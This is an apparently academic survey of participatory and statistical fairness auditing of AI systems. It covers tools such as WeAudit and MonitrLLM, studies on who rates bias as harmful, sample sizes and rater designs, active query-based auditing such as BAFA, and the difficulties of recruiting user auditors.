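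Evidence was also scattered. The cropping tweets belonged to 883 separate conversations and the Apple Card tweets to 2,071, so one user could repeat a test without knowing that someone else had already run it. Li and colleagues recommend tools that put explanations, evidence and discussion in one place.

### WeAudit, step by step

WeAudit, the tool by Deng and colleagues for auditing image generators, does much of this. IndieLabel needs an existing dataset of posts to search, but WeAudit's users create their own test cases by typing prompts. Before building it, the team watched 11 people look for harmful images with an ordinary interface. All of them struggled to explain what was wrong with an image, even when they felt that something was. Most also did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to. The tool responds to these difficulties as follows:

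1. **Compare.** The user enters two prompts and sees the images side by side. A sidebar keeps earlier results, so the user can return to them.
2. **Study worked examples.** The user can open examples from a collection of 50, drawn from expert audits. Each explains why the images might harm a group and suggests trying something related to the user's own life. Another panel shows which groups and harms other users have covered least.
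3. **Report.** A form asks what the user observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The user can tick a box to indicate that the harm concerns their own identity.
4. **Discuss.** Reports appear on a forum, where others can add evidence or disagree.
5. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author considers the images harmful.

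Researchers have since added AI agents to this workflow.

Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit with 45 students at an American university, who audited the image generator Stable Diffusion. After a ten-minute introduction, the students worked alone for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, of which 74% compared the outputs of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside the pictures for "Indian people", which were of visibly better quality.

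The study had no group working without the comparison view, so it cannot show how many of these problems the students would have found anyway. The tool's design also encouraged comparisons, and some worked examples were comparisons.

Students took more than 12 minutes on average to produce their first report, and they tried about five sets of prompts for each report. Students who viewed more worked examples reported more harms for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), though this may be partly because they copied the examples. One student viewed an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. Such a report adds little to what experts already know. Some students tried something new because of the panel of neglected topics, but race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

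### What verification can confirm

Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the crowdworkers who read a report said they understood why its author found the images harmful. Low agreement was usually due to an unclear report. In a few cases, though, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. The team suspects that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. If so, majority voting discarded minority knowledge here, as it does in labelling.

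Understanding a complaint is also different from confirming that the problem recurs. Image generators produce different pictures each time, and a set of six can look biased by chance. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often for every prompt. The chance that all six pictures show the same gender is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. A user who compares five pairs of prompts sees ten such sets, and the chance that at least one is all male or all female is

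1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰ ≈ 27%.

If a user generates ten sets of pictures and reports only the one that seems harmful, a checker who sees only that set might reasonably agree that it is. Running the same prompts several dozen more times would show whether the pattern persists, and a computer could do that easily once a user had pointed out what to count.

Discussion on the forum gave developers a different kind of check on the reports. Seventeen students posted 62 comments on 43 of them. When one student reported bias in pictures of an "angry person" and "angry women", another replied that the expressions and styles were very similar, an argument that a percentage of agreement would not have recorded. Some students preferred commenting to writing reports. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports.

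Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then reviewed the results. All found the reports informative, and several singled out the explanations of who might be harmed. However, the researchers and crowdworkers found dozens of reports hard to interpret. Three of the ten reviewers had been interviewed during the tool's design, and all ten were judging reports about another organisation's model. Their approval is good evidence that the format suits developers, but weaker evidence that the harms were new or common.

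### Who rates a biased result as harmful

Student auditors are easy to find but may not be the best people for the task. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) studied how 2,179 people in the United States reacted to biased image search results. Each participant saw four sets of results. One showed only men for a search such as "doctor", one only heterosexual couples for a search such as "weddings", and one only white people for "babies" or "CEO". The fourth showed trees or flowers as a neutral comparison. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how harmful any bias was.

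The table gives the odds that members of a marginalised group would choose a more severe rating, compared with everyone else and adjusted for the other factors in the study. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Marginalised group | Only men | Only heterosexual couples | Only white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gender | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| By sexual orientation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| By race | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.8 | 1.0 (not significant) |

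People of marginalised genders or sexual orientations gave more severe ratings in all three cases. People of marginalised races did not, even when the results showed only white people, and they rated the results showing heterosexual couples as slightly less harmful than white participants did. Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that media coverage of discrimination may have made people of all races more alert to it.

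Another problem is that some participants called the wedding pictures harmless because the couples were of different races, and overlooked the absence of same-sex couples. Others thought a search engine was working properly as long as its pictures matched the query.

People with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations also gave more severe ratings, as did people who experienced discrimination more often. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference. Kingsley and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting such "allies" to share the work with marginalised people. They also count people who are aware of social bias as allies, but their results on awareness are hard to interpret because, in all three cases, participants who called themselves "not very aware" gave more severe ratings than those who were "very aware".

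The experiment tested how severely people judged a bias the researchers had already found, not who would find a new one. The effect of participants' gender was almost as large for the all-white results as for the all-male ones, which suggests a general tendency towards severe ratings more than specialised knowledge. The effect of sexual orientation was largest for the pictures of couples, which is consistent with people being more aware of harms to their own group.

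These results could help a company recruit a panel of severe raters, but finding unknown harms requires people with varied knowledge. The lack of an effect for race is no reason to leave people of colour out. Goyal's rater pools had nearly identical averages but disagreed about particular comments, and a Pakistani student pointed out the poor pictures of Pakistani people. Allies can add to such a group, but the experiment does not show that they can replace its members.

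### Public red-teaming events

Twitter's bounty covered one narrow model. Later public events applied the idea to chatbots and other generative AI, whose users can type anything. OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on harmful ChatGPT outputs, and in 2023 the AI Village held a generative AI red-teaming exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON.

Participants in red-teaming try to make a model misbehave. A prompt that reliably produces a racist answer is strong evidence that the fault exists, because the developer can run it again. The proportion of attempts that succeed is a much weaker guide to ordinary use, because it depends on how skilled the participants were, how long they had and which harms the organisers rewarded. Someone who finds one successful prompt can also submit ten variations of it, so ten successes may reveal only one fault. Organisers can use success rates to compare two models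 if similar people attack both under the same rules, but not to estimate how often the public will encounter the harm.

Red-teaming can also miss faults that appear when nobody is trying to cause them. A student who asks for help with an essay may receive worse advice because of their dialect, but a participant looking for offensive answers would probably not notice.

### Continuous reports from everyday use

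One way to find such faults is to collect reports during everyday use. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) present a browser extension for this purpose in *MonitrLLM*. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user opens a short form, describes the conversation and what they wanted from it, says how it went and rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The user also pastes a link, from which the system retrieves the full transcript. Participants can delete their reports later, and other communities can change the form's questions.

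In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which had usable transcripts. Average satisfaction was high, at 4.19, but the students' comments or ratings indicated that 45 conversations, or 23%, had failed in some way. The failure rate was 30% when the student sent follow-up messages and 12% when one message was enough. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. An auditor with only the transcript and the rating would probably have counted it as a success.

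The trial shows that students will supply this information, but it was not a fairness audit. Its categories of failure included misunderstandings and factual errors but not bias. A single user also cannot usually tell whether the model would have treated someone else better. To detect unequal treatment, an auditor would have to compare reports from different groups, and the trial's form did not collect users' demographic details. Collecting them would make the comparison possible but would also attach sensitive information to private conversations.

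Nor does the 23% measure how often ChatGPT fails. Ojewale and colleagues asked students to report conversations they considered worth reflecting on, so the figure depends on which ones they chose. The relationship is

true odds of failure = reported odds × (share of successes reported / share of failures reported).

The reported odds of failure were 45/149, or about 0.30. Suppose the students reported half of their failures but only a tenth of their successes. The true odds would be 0.30 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.06, a failure rate of about 6%. If frustrated students instead often gave up without reporting, so that students reported a tenth of their failures and a fifth of their successes, the true rate would be about 38%. More reports of the same kind would not show which rate is right. Ojewale and colleagues propose an optional mode that also captures a random sample of conversations, which would allow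 a direct comparison.

Researchers have long used audit studies to move from individual complaints of discrimination to an estimate of how often it occurs. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the history of these studies in housing and employment. In a typical study of hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of race or gender, and count the replies. They choose the cases in advance and record every result, including the unremarkable ones. Such a study covers only one step of a process, often the invitation to an interview. It can also test only for differences that somebody has thought to vary, though users' reports can suggest which ones to try.

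Ordinary people can also measure discrimination. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large audits in which community groups worked with local researchers. Testers went through the process of looking for a home, and the results showed how widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers was across the country.

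## How many ratings and queries an audit needs

An audit of an AI system, like the housing audits of the 1970s, needs enough cases to distinguish a real gap between groups from chance, and people usually have to label those cases.

### The sample size for one comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless comments by one group of authors more often than harmless comments by another. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about this many harmless comments from each group:

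n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value of z₁ depends on how often the auditor will tolerate a false alarm, and z₂ on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, the auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683 comments per group.

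Now suppose the auditor divides authors by two genders, two age bands and four ethnicities, which makes 16 intersecting groups. With five raters per comment, the audit needs 683 × 16 × 5, or about 54,600 ratings. At 30 seconds each, that is 455 hours of work.

This total rests on several assumptions, and most of them make it too low:

- **Every comment counts as harmless.** If 30% of the comments turn out to be toxic, raters must read about 976 per group to find 683 harmless ones, and the work rises to about 650 hours.
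- **The gap is five percentage points.** Detecting 10% against 12.5% takes about 2,500 comments per group, because halving the gap nearly quadruples the sample.
- **The auditor makes one planned comparison.** Sixteen groups form 120 pairs, and at the 5% level about six pairs would show a gap by chance even if the classifier treated everyone alike. A standard correction for this (dividing 5% by 120) raises the requirement to about 1,660 comments per group.
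- **The comments are independent.** Fifty comments by one author reveal less about a group than one comment by each of 50 authors.
- **The labels are correct.** A larger sample only repeats a mistake that most raters share, such as misreading a reclaimed slur.

### Groups too small to test

Some groups are too small to provide 683 cases. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a group by chance 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴), so even four refusals out of four would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, the lowest refusal rate that would count as evidence.

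Detection improves gradually as groups grow. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, since the lack of one does not show that the model is fair to that group. An auditor can then collect more data, merge similar groups or adopt a policy that does not depend on statistical significance.

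Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found its largest gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. The gap for race and insurance status together averaged 0.70. But the smallest of these groups had 30 to 45 patients, and the study had planned no significance tests for them. Of the 15 single attributes it tested, 12 had too little data to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed.

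Chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. If a model's long-run error rate is 30% in each of 14 groups, and an audit samples 40 patients from each, the highest and lowest observed error rates would typically differ by about 25 percentage points. Reporting only that gap would make the model look badly biased.

### More items or more ratings per item

An annotation budget buys N × K ratings, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item. With 1,000 ratings, an auditor could have 1,000 comments rated once each or 200 comments rated five times each.

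The rating model used earlier splits each rating into the rater's strictness, the item's severity and a remainder. If a different person supplies every rating, the variance of the average rating is

σ²_item / N + (σ²_strictness + σ²_remainder) / (N × K).

With a fixed budget, increasing N shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best way to estimate an average is therefore to collect one rating on each of as many items as possible.

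Many evaluations compare a model with people item by item, often by the mean absolute error (MAE), rather than estimating an average. Suppose people's ratings of an item vary with a standard deviation of 1. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution, while model B's are shifted by 0.3. If the evaluation uses one rating from a person and one from each model, A will be 1.13 points from the human rating on average and B 1.15. The raters' disagreement hides nearly all of the difference between the models. If the evaluation averages 100 ratings from each source, the distances fall to 0.11 and 0.30, and B is clearly worse.

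In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose the number of items (N) and ratings per item (K). They used simulation because almost no real dataset has enough ratings per item. They fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets, including Kumar's toxicity comments, and used them to generate ratings for a large crowd and two simulated models, one matching the crowd and one slightly distorted. They then looked for the values of N and K at which a test could distinguish the models at the 5% significance level.

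Common practice is to collect three to five ratings per item, but for many metrics even five to ten were too few. With 1,000 items, mean absolute error (MAE) required at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. Whether extra items or extra ratings per item helped more depended on the metric. "Wins" counts the items on which one model comes closer than the other to the average human rating. It benefited more from extra items, because a small change in an item's average seldom changes which model is closer.

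### When the same people rate many items

Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody had rated two of them. In practice one person often rates hundreds, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. If the same K people rate every item, the variance of the average becomes

σ²_strictness / K + σ²_item / N + σ²_remainder / (N × K).

Adding items does not shrink the first term. If five people each rate the same 1,000 comments, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for strictness and 1 for each of the other two parts, the standard error of the average is 0.23. Calculated as if 5,000 different people had given the ratings, it would be 0.035, less than a sixth of the correct value.

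Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on real ratings. They used resampling, which draws repeatedly from existing data to imitate new studies. For the 350 DICES chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw N conversations at random, allowing repeats.
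2. Draw K raters, also allowing repeats, and take each one's ratings of all the drawn conversations. These form the human reference.
3. Draw K raters again for the same conversations. Their ratings stand in for model A, which is as good as a model can be.
4. Do the same for model B, then change a fixed share of its ratings at random. This share is the planted difference, and the team tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
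5. Calculate how much closer A comes to the reference than B does, and repeat everything 1,000 times.
6. Run a parallel version in which the ratings of A and B are randomly mixed, to see what differences chance produces.

To see what happens when a study ignores repeat raters, the team also drew K raters separately for each conversation. In Kumar's toxicity data, the same people rated a batch of 20 comments, so the team compared this method with one that kept the batches together. The table gives the smallest budget that detected a planted difference of 30%, with the best K at that budget in brackets.

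| Metric | DICES, repeat raters ignored | DICES, repeat raters kept | Toxicity, repeat raters ignored | Toxicity, repeat raters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| F1 | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 1,000 (1) |
| MAE | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |

On the toxicity data, ignoring repeat raters understated the budget by a factor of two to five. The DICES budgets look unaffected only because the team tried just nine budget sizes. For a planted difference of 20%, keeping the repeat raters raised the DICES budget for F1 from 5,000 to 50,000 ratings. For accuracy, 25,000 ratings had been enough, but with the repeat raters kept, even the largest budget tried, 50,000, was too small.

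With repeat raters kept, the best K was 40 or 100 for every DICES metric that detected the 30% difference, at least eight times common practice. The toxicity dataset has only about five ratings per comment, and resampling cannot add opinions that none of those raters held. This weakens its apparent evidence that one rating per comment can be enough. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble the toxicity results, so the small number of raters may explain much of the contrast between the datasets.

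The planted difference also limits what a fairness auditor can conclude from these figures. A budget of 1,000 ratings with K = 100 covers only ten conversations. That is enough to detect a model whose errors are scattered at random, because such errors show up in any ten conversations. But unfair treatment often affects only certain content, such as comments with a reclaimed slur. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations, a sample of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Spreading the same budget over 200 conversations, with five ratings each, raises that chance to 98%.

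Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work, so it is unclear whether an audit that compares groups of raters needs 40 ratings per item overall or 40 from each group. With four groups, 40 from each would mean 160 ratings per item, more than DICES has.

### Why translation studies favour more items

Research on machine translation suggests the opposite. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated text from 13 professional translators. The translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, and three of them rated each translation. The team then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings.

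For the same budget, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. Stability was measured as how often a repeated study would agree with the original about every pair of systems that the original had found significantly different.

The result fits the variance formula, because the study ranked systems by their average score over all documents. Raters' disagreements about single documents largely cancelled out in that average. Pairs of English-Chinese raters agreed at only 0.29 on how the systems ranked on one document, but at 0.85 across all the documents they shared, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. DICES metrics like MAE compare a model with people on each conversation, so the disagreements do not cancel out.

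The raters differed too. Professional translators looked for errors using detailed guidelines, while DICES raters gave their own opinions about safety. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-expert raters. They had three ratings per document, so they could not test a large K. They cite a translation study that needed at least 15 non-expert ratings per item to score single items reliably.

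A fairness auditor should therefore choose N and K according to the question. An auditor estimating how often a classifier flags harmless comments usually gains more from adding comments than from adding raters, provided that each label is reasonably reliable. Measuring how far a particular comment divides people requires more raters for that comment. If 20% of the pool would call a comment toxic, an estimate of that share from five raters has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 for 100 raters.

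Riley and colleagues also found a cheaper way to reduce noise. When the same person rated every system's translation of a document, the English-German rankings were about twice as stable as when the team assigned translations to raters freely. An auditor can have each rater judge comments from both groups, so that a strict rater raises both groups' rates alike, although this does not remove a rater's bias against one of the groups.

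### Choosing queries instead of sampling at random

Auditors also have to query the model, and its owner may charge for each query or limit how many they can make. With random sampling, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error, so halving ε takes four times as many queries. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers.

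Their auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. The auditor knows the makeup of the population and what type of model the company uses, but not which model of that type. The models still consistent with the answers so far form what researchers call the version space. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income, and only three cut-offs are possible:

| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
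|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| $30,000 | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| $40,000 | 50% | 28% | 22 points |

The auditor asks about an applicant who earns $25,000. If the model approves the applicant, the cut-off must be $20,000 and the gap 10 points. If it rejects the applicant, the gap is 20 or 22 points, so the auditor can report 21 and be wrong by at most one point. One query is enough to estimate the gap this closely, although the auditor may never learn which cut-off the lender uses.

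Yan and Zhang define the number of queries needed in the worst case recursively. For a version space V,

Cost(V) = 0 if the largest and smallest gaps in V differ by at most 2ε,

Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x) otherwise.

With ε set to one point, the cost in the example is 1. The paper proves that always picking the minimising query gives the best possible worst case among methods that make no random choices. Computing that query is infeasible for realistic models, so the paper also gives a randomised method that needs only somewhat more queries.

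Their approach guards against a company changing its model after the audit, provided the new model is of the same type and consistent with the company's earlier answers. If the lender refused the applicant on $25,000, it could later switch between the two remaining cut-offs, but the reported 21 points would still be within one point of the truth. Random sampling doesn't offer this protection. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor happens to see half of a group, and the company can then shift the gap by up to 50 points by changing its decisions about the other half.

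### Bounded Active Fairness Auditing

Nobody can list all the models that a commercial chatbot might be. *Audit Me If You Can* adapts the idea to language models with a method called Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which replaces the list with small models trained to imitate the one under audit. It estimates the difference between two groups in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case (such as a toxic comment) above a randomly chosen negative one. An audit proceeds as follows:

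1. The auditor starts with a pool of items whose correct labels and groups are already known, and queries the model on a few from each group.
2. A program trains two small language models to match every score received so far to within a tolerance, 0.01 in the final experiments. It trains one to make the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. The two resulting gaps form an interval. Its midpoint is the estimate and half its width is the uncertainty.
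4. If the interval is still too wide, the program finds the items on which the two small models disagree most. It adjusts the selection to keep the mix of groups and labels close to the pool's, and queries the audited model on the top 16.
5. The new scores rule out some of the possible gaps, and the program repeats the process from step 2.

The researchers tested BAFA on two models, each with a pool of about 50,000 items. They had deliberately biased the first, a hate speech classifier, by training it on corrupted labels, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14 between comments about white people and comments about Black people. The second, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, estimated from short biographies whether someone was a professor. Its AUC gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

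The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target. Stratified sampling is random sampling that keeps groups in proportion.

| Method | Hate speech, error 0.02 | Hate speech, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Stratified sampling with the two small models | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
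| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |

At the stricter target, BAFA needed hundreds of queries, compared with thousands for ordinary sampling. Most of the saving came from estimating the gap with the two small models, which alone cut the hate speech audit from 5,956 queries to 457. The looser target is a weak test for the biographies, because an auditor who reported a gap of zero would have been within 0.05 of the true value.

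The researchers could count queries this way because they knew the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know it and has to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop. On hate speech, this version of BAFA produced intervals that contained the true gap 95% of the time, but on the biographies they did so only 33% of the time, probably because the small models were a poor match for GPT-4.1-mini. The intervals missed by about 0.01 on average, which is within the researchers' tolerance but large when the gap itself may be only 0.02. They advise treating such intervals as a working guide rather than a guarantee.

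BAFA used 17 to 40 seconds of computing on a high-end graphics processor for each query, so it makes most sense when queries are expensive or restricted. It doesn't reduce human labelling, because the whole pool must have labels before the audit begins. Both case studies used existing datasets, but labelling 50,000 new comments with five ratings each, at 30 seconds per rating, would take about 2,080 hours. Yan and Zhang's auditor avoids this work because comparing approval rates requires no correct labels.

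### More groups and dishonest owners

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends active auditing to more than two groups. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only which of them the model treats better, so the company reveals less about its model. On the COMPAS data, the estimate was off by 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are too small to matter in practice, so the better reasons to use the new method are that it protects the company's model and handles more groups.

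An auditor can also check a company that falsifies some of its answers by sending many similar queries and taking the most common answer to each set. The method fails if the company falsifies most of its answers. In a test in which the owner could falsify up to 40% of its answers, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. However, a theoretical guarantee requires many repetitions. At a 40% falsification rate, an audit of 100 queries would need about 415 repetitions of each to be 95% sure of the result, even if the similar queries all had the same honest answer.

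Adding queries until a result is significant makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Sequential tests correct for this repeated testing. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies a sequential approach to audits where the auditor has limited access to the model.

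### What efficient querying cannot find

All these methods estimate a gap after someone has decided what to measure and which groups to compare. Ajarra and Basu's method also shows where the gap is largest, though it can only search the features in the data. On COMPAS, for example, it pointed to non-white defendants with several previous arrests.

Better-chosen queries would have helped Twitter measure the racial gap in its image crops, but they would not have revealed that the crops favoured English over Arabic script, which came to light only because an outsider thought to test text.

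## Recruitment, burden and whether findings are acted on

Better sampling and querying reduce the work an audit requires, but the auditor still has to find people who can recognise the harms in question, and someone with authority over the system has to act on what they report.

### Finding and paying user auditors

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. All 12 had involved users in auditing their own AI products, and 11 also helped sketch an ideal audit report and two possible auditing processes, one led by developers and one by users. All worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and cared about the subject, so ordinary product teams probably involve users less.

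The practitioners had turned to users after finding gaps in toolkits and internal tests. One team had created fictional user profiles to help its staff imagine other people's reactions, but it concluded that a group of white employees could not learn Black artists' views from profiles they had written themselves.

All 12 said their recruitment methods did not reach the people they wanted, even when they knew whom to look for. Six relied heavily on personal networks or earlier users. The name of the sea between Japan and Korea is disputed, and one American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from those countries to check its labels for it. Another team tried to list the combinations of identities that mattered for an image search service and was overwhelmed by the number of categories.

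Nine of the 12 had used crowdsourcing or feedback tools built into their products, because small studies could not cover enough people. One team had learned a lot from focus groups but could not run them for every language its product handled, so it posted a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers there flagged many offensive sentences that the company's model had missed. Deng and colleagues note that such platforms are organised around tasks rather than workers' identities. A team can quickly recruit many raters this way without finding the few who would understand a particular insult.

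All 12 practitioners said they paid their user auditors. Paying for a fixed task is simple, but open-ended exploration has no obvious unit to pay for. One practitioner wondered whether to pay people for time spent in the tool, for chatting or for suggesting hypotheses. Another team dropped a plan to reward good feedback because it could not define "good". A third company used stars and a leaderboard that counted endorsements from other auditors. That could discourage the most useful reports, because a harm that only one person recognises will attract few endorsements.

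Instructions create a similar difficulty. Eight practitioners wanted to give users more guidance because some users had misunderstood their tasks or left out necessary detail. Six worried that guidance would make users think like the company. For example, asking whether an answer is biased against women encourages people to check for that and overlook other problems.

### Getting a report acted on

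A company that receives thousands of reports needs a way to sort them. Majority voting fails here, as it does in labelling, because it would discard a concern that only one person raised. One practitioner gave the hypothetical example of "auditor number 39", the only person to find a sample offensive.

Yet all 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. A product manager called it distracting and counterproductive when one of them could offer only "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who disliked a result. Part of the problem is the choice of denominator. Suppose 200 people audit a chatbot and three report that it mocks their dialect. That is 1.5% of the auditors, but if only those three speak the dialect, it is 100% of the auditors who speak it. Reporting both figures would give the manager a number without hiding the complaint.

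Individual accounts can also be persuasive. Five practitioners said they collected users' own words as evidence for colleagues. One team was building a model to predict who would donate to an institution, using a database dominated by rich white donors. Conversations with donors from minority backgrounds led the team to change how it defined the problem and developed the model.

Other obstacles have little to do with the quality of reports. The industry reviewers who praised WeAudit's reports did not face them because they were judging another organisation's model. Six of the 12 practitioners feared bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. But publicity is often the only way users can put pressure on a company, as it was in the Twitter cropping case. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule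 from computer security that gives the company a fixed period to repair a fault before the person who found it may publish.

Eight practitioners said companies prioritized some users' complaints over others. One expected a complaint from a major research institute to take priority over the same complaint from someone at a community college. Another needed large-scale data to get colleagues' approval for research with a new community, but no such data existed because the company had never counted the community among its users.

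### What companies involve people in

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this kind of practice with official advice. They surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders as a way to share decision-making power more evenly. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders. They more often wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

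Practitioners involved outside stakeholders mainly through prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most of this happened late in development, once they had something to show. Testers can then point out a confusing screen or an offensive answer, but the system's purpose is usually already settled. No interviewee described choosing that purpose with intended users or other affected people.

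People who would never use the system but might feel its effects were seldom involved at all.

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected this group | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. This is weak evidence for the public, since 4% of 130 is about five people and a test on so few could miss a real difference. The survey asked each respondent about one actual system, which makes the answers more concrete than general statements of principle. But 99 of the respondents came from Prolific, a site for paid research participants that offered no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The percentages also cover all kinds of stakeholder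 involvement, not only fairness work.

The interviews suggest why earlier involvement is rare. Eight of the ten interviewees said that stakeholders' views could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said they could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers responded only to the possibility of bad press.

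Government projects can leave out stakeholders too. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 people working on algorithms in the Dutch public sector and found citizens "structurally absent" throughout the systems' development and use. Policymakers and civil servants were also less involved than developers, who ended up making policy decisions they might not have the skills to make.

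*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a mapping of 131 participatory AI projects, is more encouraging. It found people involved in defining the problem in 85 projects and in evaluation in 57, though in model development in only nine. But Mushkani included only projects that documented some way for people to influence decisions, and the collection concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. The mapping therefore shows that early participation is possible, but does not show that it is common. Only six of the 131 projects were classed as participatory audits. Most of the searches used English and German web sources, so this count may leave out audits that were harder to find.

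### Empty rooms and overused volunteers

People who sign up for a workshop may not attend. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, describes a workshop on equity in hiring software for people aged roughly 18 to 35. Ten people registered, but only one was present at the start. Three more arrived over the next 40 minutes, two of them unregistered. The planned group exercises became a single conversation among the four.

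Munarini had not collected names or email addresses, to avoid deterring people wary of surveillance, so could not send reminders. Neither the participants nor the youth association that helped recruit them received any money. The other two workshops in the series took place within larger events and drew 14 and 11 people.

The small session still produced detailed accounts of people's experiences, and one participant later helped to run the next workshop.

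Members of small communities can face the opposite problem of too many invitations. Deng and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice a harm often belong to groups that are more likely to be targets of that harm and already carry heavy burdens. Suppose 40 of a community's 400 adults are willing to help with audits. If ten organisations each want 20 participants twice a year, each volunteer would have to attend ten sessions a year on average. The organisations would also be hearing from the same 40 people, so agreement between their audits would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

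Some of the work is distressing. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One, whom they call Fiona, had worked as a content moderator. Her employer showed her sample material during recruitment and told her the job might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch violent videos from a war in her home country. She described nightmares, insomnia and suicidal thoughts among the moderators, and later set up a support group for them.

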